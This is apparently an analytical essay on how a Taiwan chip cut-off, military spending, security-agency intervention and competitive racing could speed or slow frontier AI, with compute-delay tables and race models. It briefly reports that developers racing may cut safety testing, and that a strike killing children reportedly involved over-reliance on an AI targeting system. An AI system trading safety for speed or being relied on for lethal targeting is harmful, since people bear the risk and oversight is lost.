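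A settlement could leave the world's chip output unchanged but send more of it to China. China might blockade Taiwan or seize outlying islands to win concessions without a full invasion. The United States might then agree to loosen its export controls, or to let China have technology from TSMC or ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. If American developers permanently lost a fifth of their new chips in such a deal, their total stock would gradually approach 20% below its baseline, a delay of about three months. Chinese developers would gain much more than three months because they start from a far smaller stock.

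### How long would recovery take?

Published estimates of how long it would take to replace Taiwan's chip output vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report that estimates other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion that predicts world microprocessor production at "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years."

The shorter estimate depends on what "catch up" means. Samsung or Intel might make a comparable chip within 20 months, but the shortage would last until someone made such chips in comparable numbers. TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that this takes far longer. TSMC had its own engineers, its usual suppliers and an enormous budget, yet Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expected real independence from Taiwan to come at least five years after its first American chips. A competitor without TSMC's staff would probably take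 at least as long. Twenty months is more believable for a shortage caused by a long blockade or by damage to fabs that TSMC can repair.

The 15-year estimate comes from a 2022 discussion among chip-policy specialists. They considered the loss of Taiwan's entire chip industry, including the many small firms that supply specialized materials, and put the cost of replacing it in the trillions of dollars. One participant thought that even if replacement fabs were built in a few years, they might produce too few working chips because the people who know how to run them would be stuck in Taiwan.

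That is probably too pessimistic for AI. The estimate covers chips of every kind, and AI companies could outbid carmakers and phone makers for whatever capacity survived, much as chipmakers outbid other users of helium. Trillions of dollars also looked harder to raise in 2022 than it does now, when annual spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion, about 16 times TSMC's entire investment budget for 2026. But a war over Taiwan would cause a deep recession, which would shrink AI companies' budgets. Data centers also need many ordinary chips for their power supplies and networks, and those would be scarce too.

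If a war destroyed the fabs, AI chip production would take perhaps three to six years to regain its pre-war level. This guess rests mainly on the single case of Arizona. Recovery could be faster if governments waived permits and paid for round-the-clock construction in an emergency, but the loss of TSMC's engineers would slow it.

### A cut-off in numbers

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute and the total normally grows 2.5-fold a year, so it would gain 150 units in the next 12 months. But a war cuts new supply to a fifth of that, 30 units a year, for 20 months.

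1. Without the war, the stock after 20 months is 100 × 2.5^(20/12), or about 460.
2. With the war, it is 100 plus 20 months of supply at 30 a year, which makes 150.
3. The baseline stock is about 3.1 times as large. At 2.5-fold growth a year, it takes about 15 months to grow 3.1-fold, so the delay is about 15 months.

This estimate assumes that every chip already installed keeps running, and it measures the delay in compute. If k, the share of progress that depends on growth in compute, is between 0.6 and 1, the delay in ability is 9 to 15 months.

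What happens next matters as much as the 20 months themselves. The table compares three ways that supply could return.

| When the cut-off ends | Delay in compute at that point | Delay a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Fabs return at once to their planned pre-war expansion | 15 months | 4 months |
| The stock resumes 2.5-fold growth from its lower level | 15 months | 15 months |
| Fabs restart at their old output and expand from there | 15 months | 18 months, rising toward 20 |

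The first row shows the best outcome that could follow a blockade. TSMC would have to keep expanding during the blockade to achieve it, which is hard when new machines cannot reach the island. It might come close if the blockade lasted a few months, but after 20 months the last row is more realistic, even if nobody had fired at a fab.

Destroyed fabs would make the delay much longer. If supply stayed at 30 units a year for three years and then restarted at the pre-war rate, compute would be 28 months behind at the end of the cut-off and would eventually fall 36 months behind. This probably overstates the loss, because surviving fabs would surely expand during those three years. The baseline also assumes that compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, to almost 16 times its starting level, and shortages of power or money might well have prevented that in peacetime.

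Using current growth rates hardly changes the 15-month figure. The rate of 2.5-fold a year is already recent, and TSMC's figures give two lower rates. Its revenue from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, rose 22% in the third quarter, according to Market Business News, and four such quarters would make 2.2-fold growth. Its total revenue is growing 44% a year, but that is only a lower bound on growth in compute, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

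| Yearly growth without a war | Stock after 20 months, no war | Stock after 20 months, supply cut to a fifth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 460 | 150 | 15 months |
| 2.2-fold | 376 | 141 | 15 months |
| 1.44-fold | 184 | 115 | 15 to 16 months |

The delay barely changes with the normal growth rate, because in each case growth nearly stops for 20 months and most of that time is lost. The share of supply that survives matters more. If Arizona, Samsung and Intel could together provide half of normal first-year additions, or 75 units a year, the stock would reach 225 and the delay would fall to about nine months. Finding out how many AI chips could be made and packaged outside Taiwan would therefore improve this estimate more than knowing the exact growth rate would.

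By the same calculation, AI models would reach a one-month time horizon in nine or ten months without a war. If the cut-off began today, they would take about 17 to 24 months, depending on how much progress still relies on new chips.

Developers would try to shorten the wait by moving chips from serving customers to research. A company that uses half its compute to serve customers could double its research compute by ending that service. Since compute normally takes nine months to double, this could win back as much as nine of the 15 months. The company would lose most of its revenue, although with so few chips for sale it would also have less to spend money on. Most developers would presumably raise prices and move only some of their chips, which would win back less time.

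### Would the United States or China lose more?

American developers would lose more growth, because they buy most of the chips Taiwan makes. It is harder to say whether they would also lose their lead. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the American lead depends largely on access to Taiwanese chips, so a cut-off could give China a chance to catch up or pull ahead. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute, and that in a war the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling.

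The United States' larger stock of compute favors it for the first couple of years. By Bogaart and colleagues' figures, China would need roughly seven times its present compute to match the United States, even if the United States added none. That would take 26 months if China's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, and China would have to sustain that growth with domestic fabs that have struggled to make good chips in large numbers.

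A longer war could shift the balance toward China. Its fabs are on the mainland, where only a direct attack or a tight blockade would stop them, and they could keep expanding while the United States was still trying to replace TSMC. Chinese developers also have more practice at working with few chips. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, matched leading American models after training on far fewer processors, though a shortage of compute later forced the company to delay its next model. The American lead in compute would probably survive a cut-off of 20 months, but after four or five years the lead would depend on which country had built more fabs.

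Progress at the world's frontier would slow in either case, because the leading models are American and a Chinese developer that reached the same level later would not make any milestone arrive sooner.

### How likely is a conflict over Taiwan?

Forecasts of a Taiwan war mostly cover invasions, but AI forecasters also need the odds of more limited conflicts. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reports that the prediction market Manifold gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. These odds appear to leave out blockades and other actions short of full invasion, and other markets put the chance of a more limited conflict higher. The essay's author thought 22% was a bit high and had bet against it.

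The odds also need updating, because no invasion has happened since the essay appeared. It gives the Chinese leader Xi Jinping's age as 72, so it was written between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If the risk was spread evenly over the period, the 22% has fallen to between 10% and 16% for the time left until the end of 2027, and the 37% has fallen to roughly 27% to 33%. These adjustments account only for the passage of time, not for news such as how far the Iran war has tied down American forces.

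Much of the concern about 2027 comes from Xi's order that the Chinese military be ready to invade Taiwan by then. The order does not mean China has decided to attack, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick list reasons for it to wait, including a weak economy and corruption scandals in its military. But they also argue that cutting off Taiwan's chips would hurt the United States less as more fabs and packaging plants open in Arizona, so if China wanted to slow American AI, it would do better to act before about 2030. They expect political motives to matter more than AI in any such decision.

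A forecaster who wants to turn these odds into the chance of a chip cut-off has to add blockades that halt production and subtract invasions that leave it running, though such invasions are probably rare. The same odds imply an 8% to 12% chance that an invasion comes before an AI milestone nine or ten months away, and a chance close to a third that it comes before one expected around 2030.

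## Whether military demand speeds AI up

A war can also change the pace of AI through what governments buy. The argument that war speeds up technology is roughly that a government that fears defeat spends freely, pays for risky ideas, puts its best scientists on one problem and buys the result before any civilian market exists. The Second World War brought radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb into use within about five years. For war to speed up AI in the same way now, military spending would have to add noticeably to what companies already spend, and armies would have to want more capable general models. Much of what they are buying is cheap drones.

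### Research in the Second World War

Before World War II, the US government funded very little research outside agriculture. In 1940 President Roosevelt approved a committee to pay for military research, and this committee became the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). By 1945 it had signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind almost one in eight American patents.

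For *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected the records of every OSRD contract and matched the resulting patents to places and fields. They treated each field of technology in each county as a cluster, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT ran the main radar laboratory. They calculated the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded, then compared clusters with larger and smaller shares over the years 1930 to 1970.

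Until 1940 the clusters grew in parallel. The heavily funded ones surged during the war, fell back when it ended, and then grew rapidly in the 1950s. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their prewar level, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level.

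OSRD might have picked places and fields that were about to boom anyway. Gross and Sampat think this unlikely, because OSRD chose projects by whether they would help win the war soon. It put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because it saw rockets as weapons for a later war. A harder problem is that the comparison measures gaps between clusters, which can widen when talented engineers move from one to another, say from Ohio to Boston, even if the country gains nothing overall. But the United States pulled away from other countries in the fields that OSRD had funded, which suggests that the country as a whole gained too.

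These gains took 15 to 25 years, as new firms and researchers gathered around the wartime laboratories. That is far too slow to affect an AI milestone expected within a year or two. The radar project is better evidence of a quick gain. MIT claimed in 1946 that five years of work had advanced the field by 25 years, though it was judging its own laboratory. Even if MIT was right, radar had been a small field with little money, and the government could move physicists into it from other work. AI already has more money and talent than almost any other field, so a war would add less.

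### Does defense research draw in private research?

Government research could displace private research by hiring the same scientists. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) tested this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* with data on industries in many rich countries and on individual firms in France. Governments may favor industries that are already growing, which would make public money look more effective than it is. The economists therefore used predicted changes in defense research, which depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's prospects.

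One study found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led to roughly 4% to 6% more privately funded research in the same industry, and that productivity rose as well. Another study, summarized in ITIF's *Fact of the Week*, found a smaller effect across US states, where 10% more military research led to 1.1% to 1.4% more private research.

The effect is harder to find in the economy as a whole. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) classified every major change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five US agencies, then tracked productivity over the following 15 years. When civilian agencies' funding raised the government's accumulated stock of research by 1%, productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%, mostly after eight years or more. They found little sign that defense research raised productivity permanently. It led companies to spend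 more on research, but only temporarily.

Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest two reasons. The military classifies much of its research, so other people can't build on it, and it spends more on developing particular products than on basic knowledge. Their estimates for defense are imprecise, though, and the benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear. The findings are compatible if defense money puts more researchers to work on military problems but benefits everyone else late or very little. Forecasts of frontier AI should therefore assume few spillovers from a military research program and count mainly the compute and staff it adds directly.

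### What military money bought in computing

Early computers are a closer comparison. The US Army paid for ENIAC, which the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* describes as the first general-purpose digital computer, to calculate artillery tables, but engineers finished it only after the fighting had ended. Britain's Colossus machines did help codebreakers during the war, but the government then kept them secret until the 1970s, so most computer designers learned nothing from them.

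The Cold War did more for computing than the Second World War had, because the funding continued for decades. IBM learned to build large computers in quantity through its work on SAGE, the Air Force's air-defense network. In the early 1960s the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made, mainly for missiles and spacecraft, and those orders helped manufacturers lower prices. The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, also funded AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, often without asking for weapons in return.

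The Vietnam War then helped to end that freedom. In 1969, with the war increasingly unpopular, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct and apparent link to a specific military function. Congress loosened the wording a year later, but DARPA had already begun to favor projects likely to be useful sooner. AI funding shrank in the 1970s partly because of this shift and partly because researchers had promised more than they could deliver, though it is hard to say how much each contributed.

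DARPA tried again with Strategic Computing, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). DARPA planned to develop faster chips and computers, use them to build machine intelligence, and put that into a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The program paid for better parallel computers, cheap chip fabrication for university designers and a great deal of training for young researchers, but it did not produce machine intelligence. The vehicle could follow a road slowly in good conditions but was far from ready for a battlefield.

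In 1983, DARPA could pay for hardware on a schedule, but nobody knew which methods would work, and computers were too weak to run the ones that later did. Funding would probably be more effective today, because developers now have methods that improve fairly predictably with more compute. A government that bought enough chips could expect a more capable model, but companies are already buying chips as fast as suppliers can make them.

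### The Pentagon's budget beside private spending

The Trump administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure for the 2027 fiscal year, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. In May, Edwards (2026) gave a lower figure in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, $29.5 billion for secure data centers, AI supercomputers and chips. Military spending would be most likely to affect the pace of AI development at the higher figure.

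If Congress approved all $46 billion and the Pentagon spent it on compute within a year, it would add about 4.6% to the world's capital spending on AI, which Epoch AI expected to approach $1 trillion. If the stock of AI compute would otherwise grow from 100 units to 250 that year, the Pentagon's money would add about seven units, which is 11 days of normal growth by the end of the year. Even compared only with the $600 billion or more that five American technology companies are projected to invest in 2026, the money would put compute less than three weeks ahead.

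The gain depends heavily on whether the chips are really extra and who gets to use them.

| What happens to the $46 billion of compute | Effect on progress |
|---|---|
| Suppliers make extra chips, and AI developers in general can use them | 11 to 18 days gained |
| Suppliers can't make more, so companies get fewer chips | No gain, and a small delay if the Pentagon keeps its chips for other work |
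| One developer with a tenth of the world's AI compute gets all of it | About three months gained by that developer |

The second row is closest to the present market, since TSMC already can't meet demand. The third row describes something like a national AI project, which would bring the world's frontier forward only if the chosen developer was already at or near it. The project's three months of extra compute would mean two to three months of extra ability if k, the share of progress that depends on growth in compute, is between 0.6 and 1.

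The Pentagon may not get the money. The $46 billion is part of a $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by simple majority. Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a package of that size was "not going to happen," according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He added that any smaller version would have to deal with the shortfall that Iran and Venezuela had left in the defense budget. President Trump insisted that the total request could not shrink, but a headline alongside Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* said reconciliation appeared to have hit a dead end.

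Senators saved part of the package by moving nearly $69 billion into the ordinary defense bill. Their priorities show what a military wants most during a war. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $47.2 billion for munitions and $32 billion for interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles and drones. It also lists an extra $170 million for air and missile defense software.

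The Iran war has taken money away from military AI. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that commands mostly buy AI software from the same accounts that pay for training, maintenance and daily operations, and that the war drained those accounts. In June the White House ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Later that month it asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, including $21 billion to replace munitions, but nothing specifically for the software its orders required. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy." Lackey acknowledges working for a company that sells planning software to the military and would profit from dedicated AI funding, but that doesn't affect the budget figures.

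### Drones in Ukraine, Maven in Iran

Some military AI has advanced because of war. In Ukraine, pilots steer small attack drones by radio, and enemy jamming can break the link as a drone nears its target. Engineers added onboard computers that can recognize the target and fly the last stretch without the pilot. The software has to run on a small battery-powered chip that is cheap enough to lose with the drone. Frontier developers run enormous models in data centers, so solving the drone problem does little to improve their models.

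Drone budgets have grown very quickly. Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones* links the increase to the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East, where cheap drones have forced defenders to use up expensive interceptors. But little of that money is for AI research. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down a $53.6 billion request, which includes $16.9 billion for unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defenses against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics. Collaborative autonomy, the item closest to AI research, would get $4.5 billion, about a twelfth of the total.

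The Pentagon's technology chief has said the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep the drone programs going if Congress refuses to fund them. So if the larger package failed, the drone boom could survive even if the AI data centers did not.

Wars can still encourage AI spending indirectly, by showing other governments what the technology can do. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge that smaller wars are likely to accelerate military AI competition because armies test systems in combat and other states copy what works. They don't estimate the size of this effect. They also find that human skill with drones has spread from war zones to groups such as Mexican drug cartels, but knowledge of AI so far has not.

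In the Iran war, the American military got more use out of existing AI. Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude, a general model that Anthropic also sells to businesses.

One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If the reports are right, the military urgently needed current data and people who acted on warnings, and a larger training run would not have supplied either.

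### How security agencies slow the work

A government that values AI for war also has reasons to restrict it. After the Pentagon refused to accept Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrusted suppliers out of military systems. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

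The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a California court had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

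The dispute has not visibly slowed Anthropic, and METR found that the company's progress was speeding up in 2026. The military was never a large customer, since its 2025 contract with Anthropic was capped at $200 million. Exclusion from military work would matter more if it drove away commercial customers or if other agencies excluded Anthropic too. It could also slow military AI by leaving the armed forces without one of the best available models.

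The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has intervened more directly in research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

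Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with the agency. By December 4, neither the NSA nor either company had publicly confirmed the request.

Even a complete pause on cryptography research would hardly delay general AI, because the field is narrow and the companies could move the same researchers and chips to other problems. The NSA's review of unreleased models could have a larger effect. VandeHei reports that the agency occasionally slows such models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. These delays mainly affect the public at first, and would slow development only if they lasted long enough to cut a developer's revenue.

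Secrecy can also slow research. If companies have to keep discoveries within small teams with security clearance, their other researchers can't build on them, and other companies may spend months rediscovering them. The slowdown would be smaller now than ten years ago, because frontier developers already publish little about their best methods.

In a larger war, the government could also take over compute. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones. Unlike a break in chip supplies, requisitioning would take chips that developers were already using. If a developer's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, losing a tenth of it would set the developer back about six weeks, and losing half would set it back about nine months. The developer would make up most of the delay if the government returned the chips.

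### Judging a particular war

Five questions help to decide whether a war would add to frontier research or divert it.

- **Would the government's money produce more chips?** When fabs have spare capacity, a large order can bring compute forward. When they are full, as now, the order takes chips from someone else. In a war over Taiwan, Washington might have plenty of money and very little to buy.
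- **Who would use the compute?** Chips in a classified data center that analyzes satellite images do nothing for frontier training. The same chips in the hands of a leading developer could be worth months.
- **What does the military lack?** An army short of interceptors buys interceptors. A long contest over code-breaking, cyberattacks or weapons design would give a government a stronger reason to pay for the most capable general models.
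- **How long will the demand last?** A short war may end before any new chips arrive, while decades of steady funding, as in the Cold War, can build an industry.
- **What would developers lose?** The estimate should subtract any compute the government takes, staff who move to classified work, research it stops and revenue from models it holds back. A requisition of 10% of a developer's chips would cost that developer more than twice the 11 to 18 days that the whole $46 billion might gain.

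## When a race makes the participants faster

Rivalry can change the pace of AI development even without government spending. A company that fears losing its lead may buy more chips, devote more of its chips to research or cut back on testing. Economists have modeled such races for decades, mostly as contests for a patent, and researchers have adapted the models to AI.

Suppose a company looking for a breakthrough succeeds at random, at a rate of 0.2 a year. The average wait is one divided by the rate, or five years. If a second company looks independently and has the same success rate, the combined rate is 0.4 and the average wait until one of them succeeds falls to 2.5 years. But if the two companies have to split a fixed supply of chips, each may manage a rate of only 0.1, which brings the combined rate back to 0.2 and the average wait back to five years.

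A race speeds up development only if it increases total inputs, moves more of them into research or gets more out of them. While chip fabs are at full capacity, a bidding war between developers mainly raises the price of chips, though higher prices may pay for more fabs later.

Even the fall to 2.5 years assumes that success depends on luck, so the second company may succeed when the first does not. If progress instead accumulates steadily as developers add compute, two equal companies reach a milestone at the same time and the second saves no time. Frontier AI involves some luck and some steady progress, so the number of competitors matters less than how they change each other's effort.

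### How rivals change each other's effort

*Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury 1979) models firms that each commit their research money at the start. A new rival reduces a firm's chance of winning but not its costs, so each firm spends less, but total effort still rises and the discovery comes sooner. In the example above, two companies might each cut their rate from 0.2 to 0.15, which would make the wait 3.3 years.

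Lee and Wilde (1980), in an article also titled *Market Structure And Innovation*, reversed the result for individual firms by assuming that firms pay as they go and stop when somebody wins. A new rival then reduces a firm's expected costs as well as its expected prize, and each firm spends more. If both companies raised their rate to 0.25, the wait would be two years. AI developers have both kinds of cost. They have to keep paying for a data center whoever wins, but they can stop renting chips or lay off staff.

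In both models, the winner takes the whole prize. In Reinganum's *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982), the losers can profit by copying. The more profitable copying is, the more slowly each firm works, and extra rivals may then bring the discovery forward or delay it.

Effort may also depend on who is ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that a tiny lead can make the other firm drop out if it has no way to overtake. The race continues if the follower can overtake, for instance by finishing a stage of research first or by gaining ground before the leader notices. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes.

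Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, gets nearly the opposite result by assuming that a firm's past research keeps adding to its chance of success. The leader can then ease off, while the follower eventually works harder. One of his examples is the race to sequence the human genome. After the company Celera challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sped up sharply.

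Laboratory experiments give mixed evidence on how the gap between competitors affects their effort. Kassab and Xie (2025) found that people in simulated patent races put in the most effort when tied, less when leading and the least when behind. In *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, leaders invested no more than followers who were fairly close behind, and competition continued as the gap widened.

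### Competition in real industries

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, compared competition with patenting in 17 British industries from 1973 to 1994, using data on 311 firms. They gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often, and treated low profit margins as a sign of strong competition. Innovation rose with competition until margins fell to about 5%, then declined as competition increased further, forming an upside-down U. The pattern held when they used privatizations, European trade reforms and merger rulings to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused.

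Their explanation depends on how close the firms are in technology. Firms with equally good technology innovate to escape competition, because pulling ahead lets them earn more. A firm that is far behind already earns little, and stronger competition reduces what it would gain by catching up.

Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) judge in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* that the upside-down U relationship between competition and innovation has held up reasonably well, though Griffith helped discover it. They also cite a study that found less innovation with more competition in the United States and one that found the reverse in Spain. Overall, competition and innovation tend to rise together. Evidence from antitrust cases is also mixed. Innovation increased after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T, but another study found that innovation was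 higher while illegal cartels operated than after prosecutors ended them.

The leading AI developers look like the level firms in this theory, since their best models are so close in ability. Competition therefore probably pushes them to innovate more. These studies are evidence that competition speeds up innovation, but they can't be used to estimate by how many months, because patent counts can't be converted into time.

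### Trading safety for speed

A developer may also try to win by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a contest between teams whose ability varies at random. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, and its score is its ability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance that this AI works without disaster equals the winner's safety level, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

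How much a team risks depends on what the model calls enmity. At zero, a team doesn't mind who wins. At one, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses

safety = μ ÷ (enmity × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1

where μ is the range of ability among teams. A large μ means that skill decides the race and that cutting safety gains little. The table applies the formulas with μ set to 1.

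| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% risk of disaster | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every pair of columns. Adding teams may not raise the risk when skill matters more and teams know only their own ability, because the winner of a large field is then probably a very able team with little need to take risks.

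Knowledge is dangerous in this model because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead. People behaved somewhat like this in an experiment by Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their risk of a setback. The players didn't know how many rounds there would be, and the prize went to whoever was ahead at the end, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game to compare people with language models. Falling behind pushed players toward the unsafe choice, as the first paper's title indicates.

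The model of Armstrong and colleagues determines which team wins but not when. If every team cuts its safety precautions equally, they finish in the same order, and any time saved depends on how much the precautions were slowing them down.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes three companies competing during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The period would last 18 months if the companies race, and 69 months if they follow a common rule on how much compute they may use for research.

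Gan's comparison of 18 months with racing and 69 months without it depends on the model's assumptions, so it doesn't show that racing makes AI development almost four times as fast. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario, then set the strength of the contest so that companies would choose to use half their compute for research. The 69 months come from the rule that would be best for the companies jointly if full speed carried a 75% chance of catastrophe. By Gan's formula, that rule would cut research to about 0.06% of compute. Companies that saw much less danger would have less reason to slow down that much, even without rivals.

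The same formula gives a more useful estimate of how much time a race can save by moving chips into research. Companies finish in 22.1 months if they use a quarter of their compute for research, and in 18 months if they use half. A race that made every developer double its research share in this way would therefore save about four months. Under the delay rule, doubling research compute would save up to nine months. Gan's figure is lower partly because compute in the model doubles every six months instead of nine, and because the extra research takes time to build up.

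Cutting safety research would save much less time. Companies in Gan's model use 5% of their compute for it, and moving all of that into capability research would shorten the takeoff period by only about two weeks. A developer might save more time by skipping tests that hold up its next training run, because those tests take up time more than chips.

### When rivals hold back

Rivals don't always race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, but the firms slow down out of self-interest when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, so the pace can depend on what each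 firm expects the other to do.

Models of competing states differ for a similar reason. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that states care about relative power and treat the danger from AI as a more distant problem, so each cuts safety to the minimum whatever the other does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a state that loses the race without a disaster may still do nearly as well as the winner. If the winner's advantage is small enough, both states can prefer a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most fields). Which result applies depends on how much a state would lose by coming second, and neither model can establish that.

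Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues on secrecy. If a firm can hide its progress, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes it harder for both to hold back. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their safety level only once, so they can't reward a rival for holding back or punish it for speeding up. AI developers make such choices repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is more relevant to them. Hidden progress, such as Anthropic's unreleased models, is also a real problem.

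### No finish line, and ideas that leak

The models of a single prize may not fit AI. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI has no finish line comparable to landing on the Moon, and that a lead brings only temporary rewards. One possible exception is AI that improves itself so quickly that the leader's advantage keeps growing, but they expect hardware and electricity to limit this.

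Competition can speed up research even when there is no finish line. In a patent race the loser eventually stops, whereas companies that compete for customers have to keep improving. Aghion and colleagues assume this kind of step-by-step competition, and in their theory closely matched firms still innovate to get ahead. The lack of a final prize is a better argument against taking extreme risks to come first than against the idea that rivalry speeds up research.

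Arbel and Tokson's second objection is that ideas spread to competitors. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. So when a leader moves faster, it can speed up its rivals too. But leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking tools have lasted for decades, because copying those technologies takes factories and practical know-how as well as ideas.

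Leaks can speed up or slow down progress at the frontier. A follower that copies the leader doesn't directly improve the best model, but it may improve the idea, which the leader can then use. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques after R1 appeared. Copying also reduces the reward for going first, which slows research in Reinganum's model. Yet Kassab and Xie's players invested more after knowledge had spilled over in the previous round. In Gan's model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule.

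Secrecy protects the reward but makes companies repeat each other's work. In the example of two companies that each succeed at a rate of 0.2 per year, suppose half of the second company's work duplicates the first's. The combined rate is then 0.3, and the average wait is 3.3 years instead of 2.5. If all of the second company's work duplicates the first's, it doesn't shorten the wait at all.

Secrecy also keeps developers from combining their discoveries. If two developers each find a different way to double what they get from their training compute, sharing would give both of them two doublings instead of one. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold, the extra doubling equals about four months of progress, though the estimate for methods is very uncertain.

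### Signs that a race is adding speed

Higher spending on chips is weak evidence that a race is speeding up AI development, because it may reflect higher prices or growing demand from customers. It would be stronger evidence if developers' orders led chipmakers to build fabs earlier than customer demand alone would justify. Even then, the effect on AI would come only once those fabs were producing chips.

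Moving chips from serving customers to research could speed up AI development sooner. To tell whether a race is causing such a shift, outsiders would need to know how each developer divides its compute and whether the research share rises when a rival closes the gap. If the share rises just as much when the developer is comfortably ahead, something other than the race is probably responsible.

Launch dates can mislead, because a company can respond to a rival by releasing a model it had already finished. The start and end dates of training runs are better evidence, as are changes to internal plans, like the Human Genome Project's decision to move its target date two years earlier. Shortening safety tests speeds up development only if the next training run also starts sooner.

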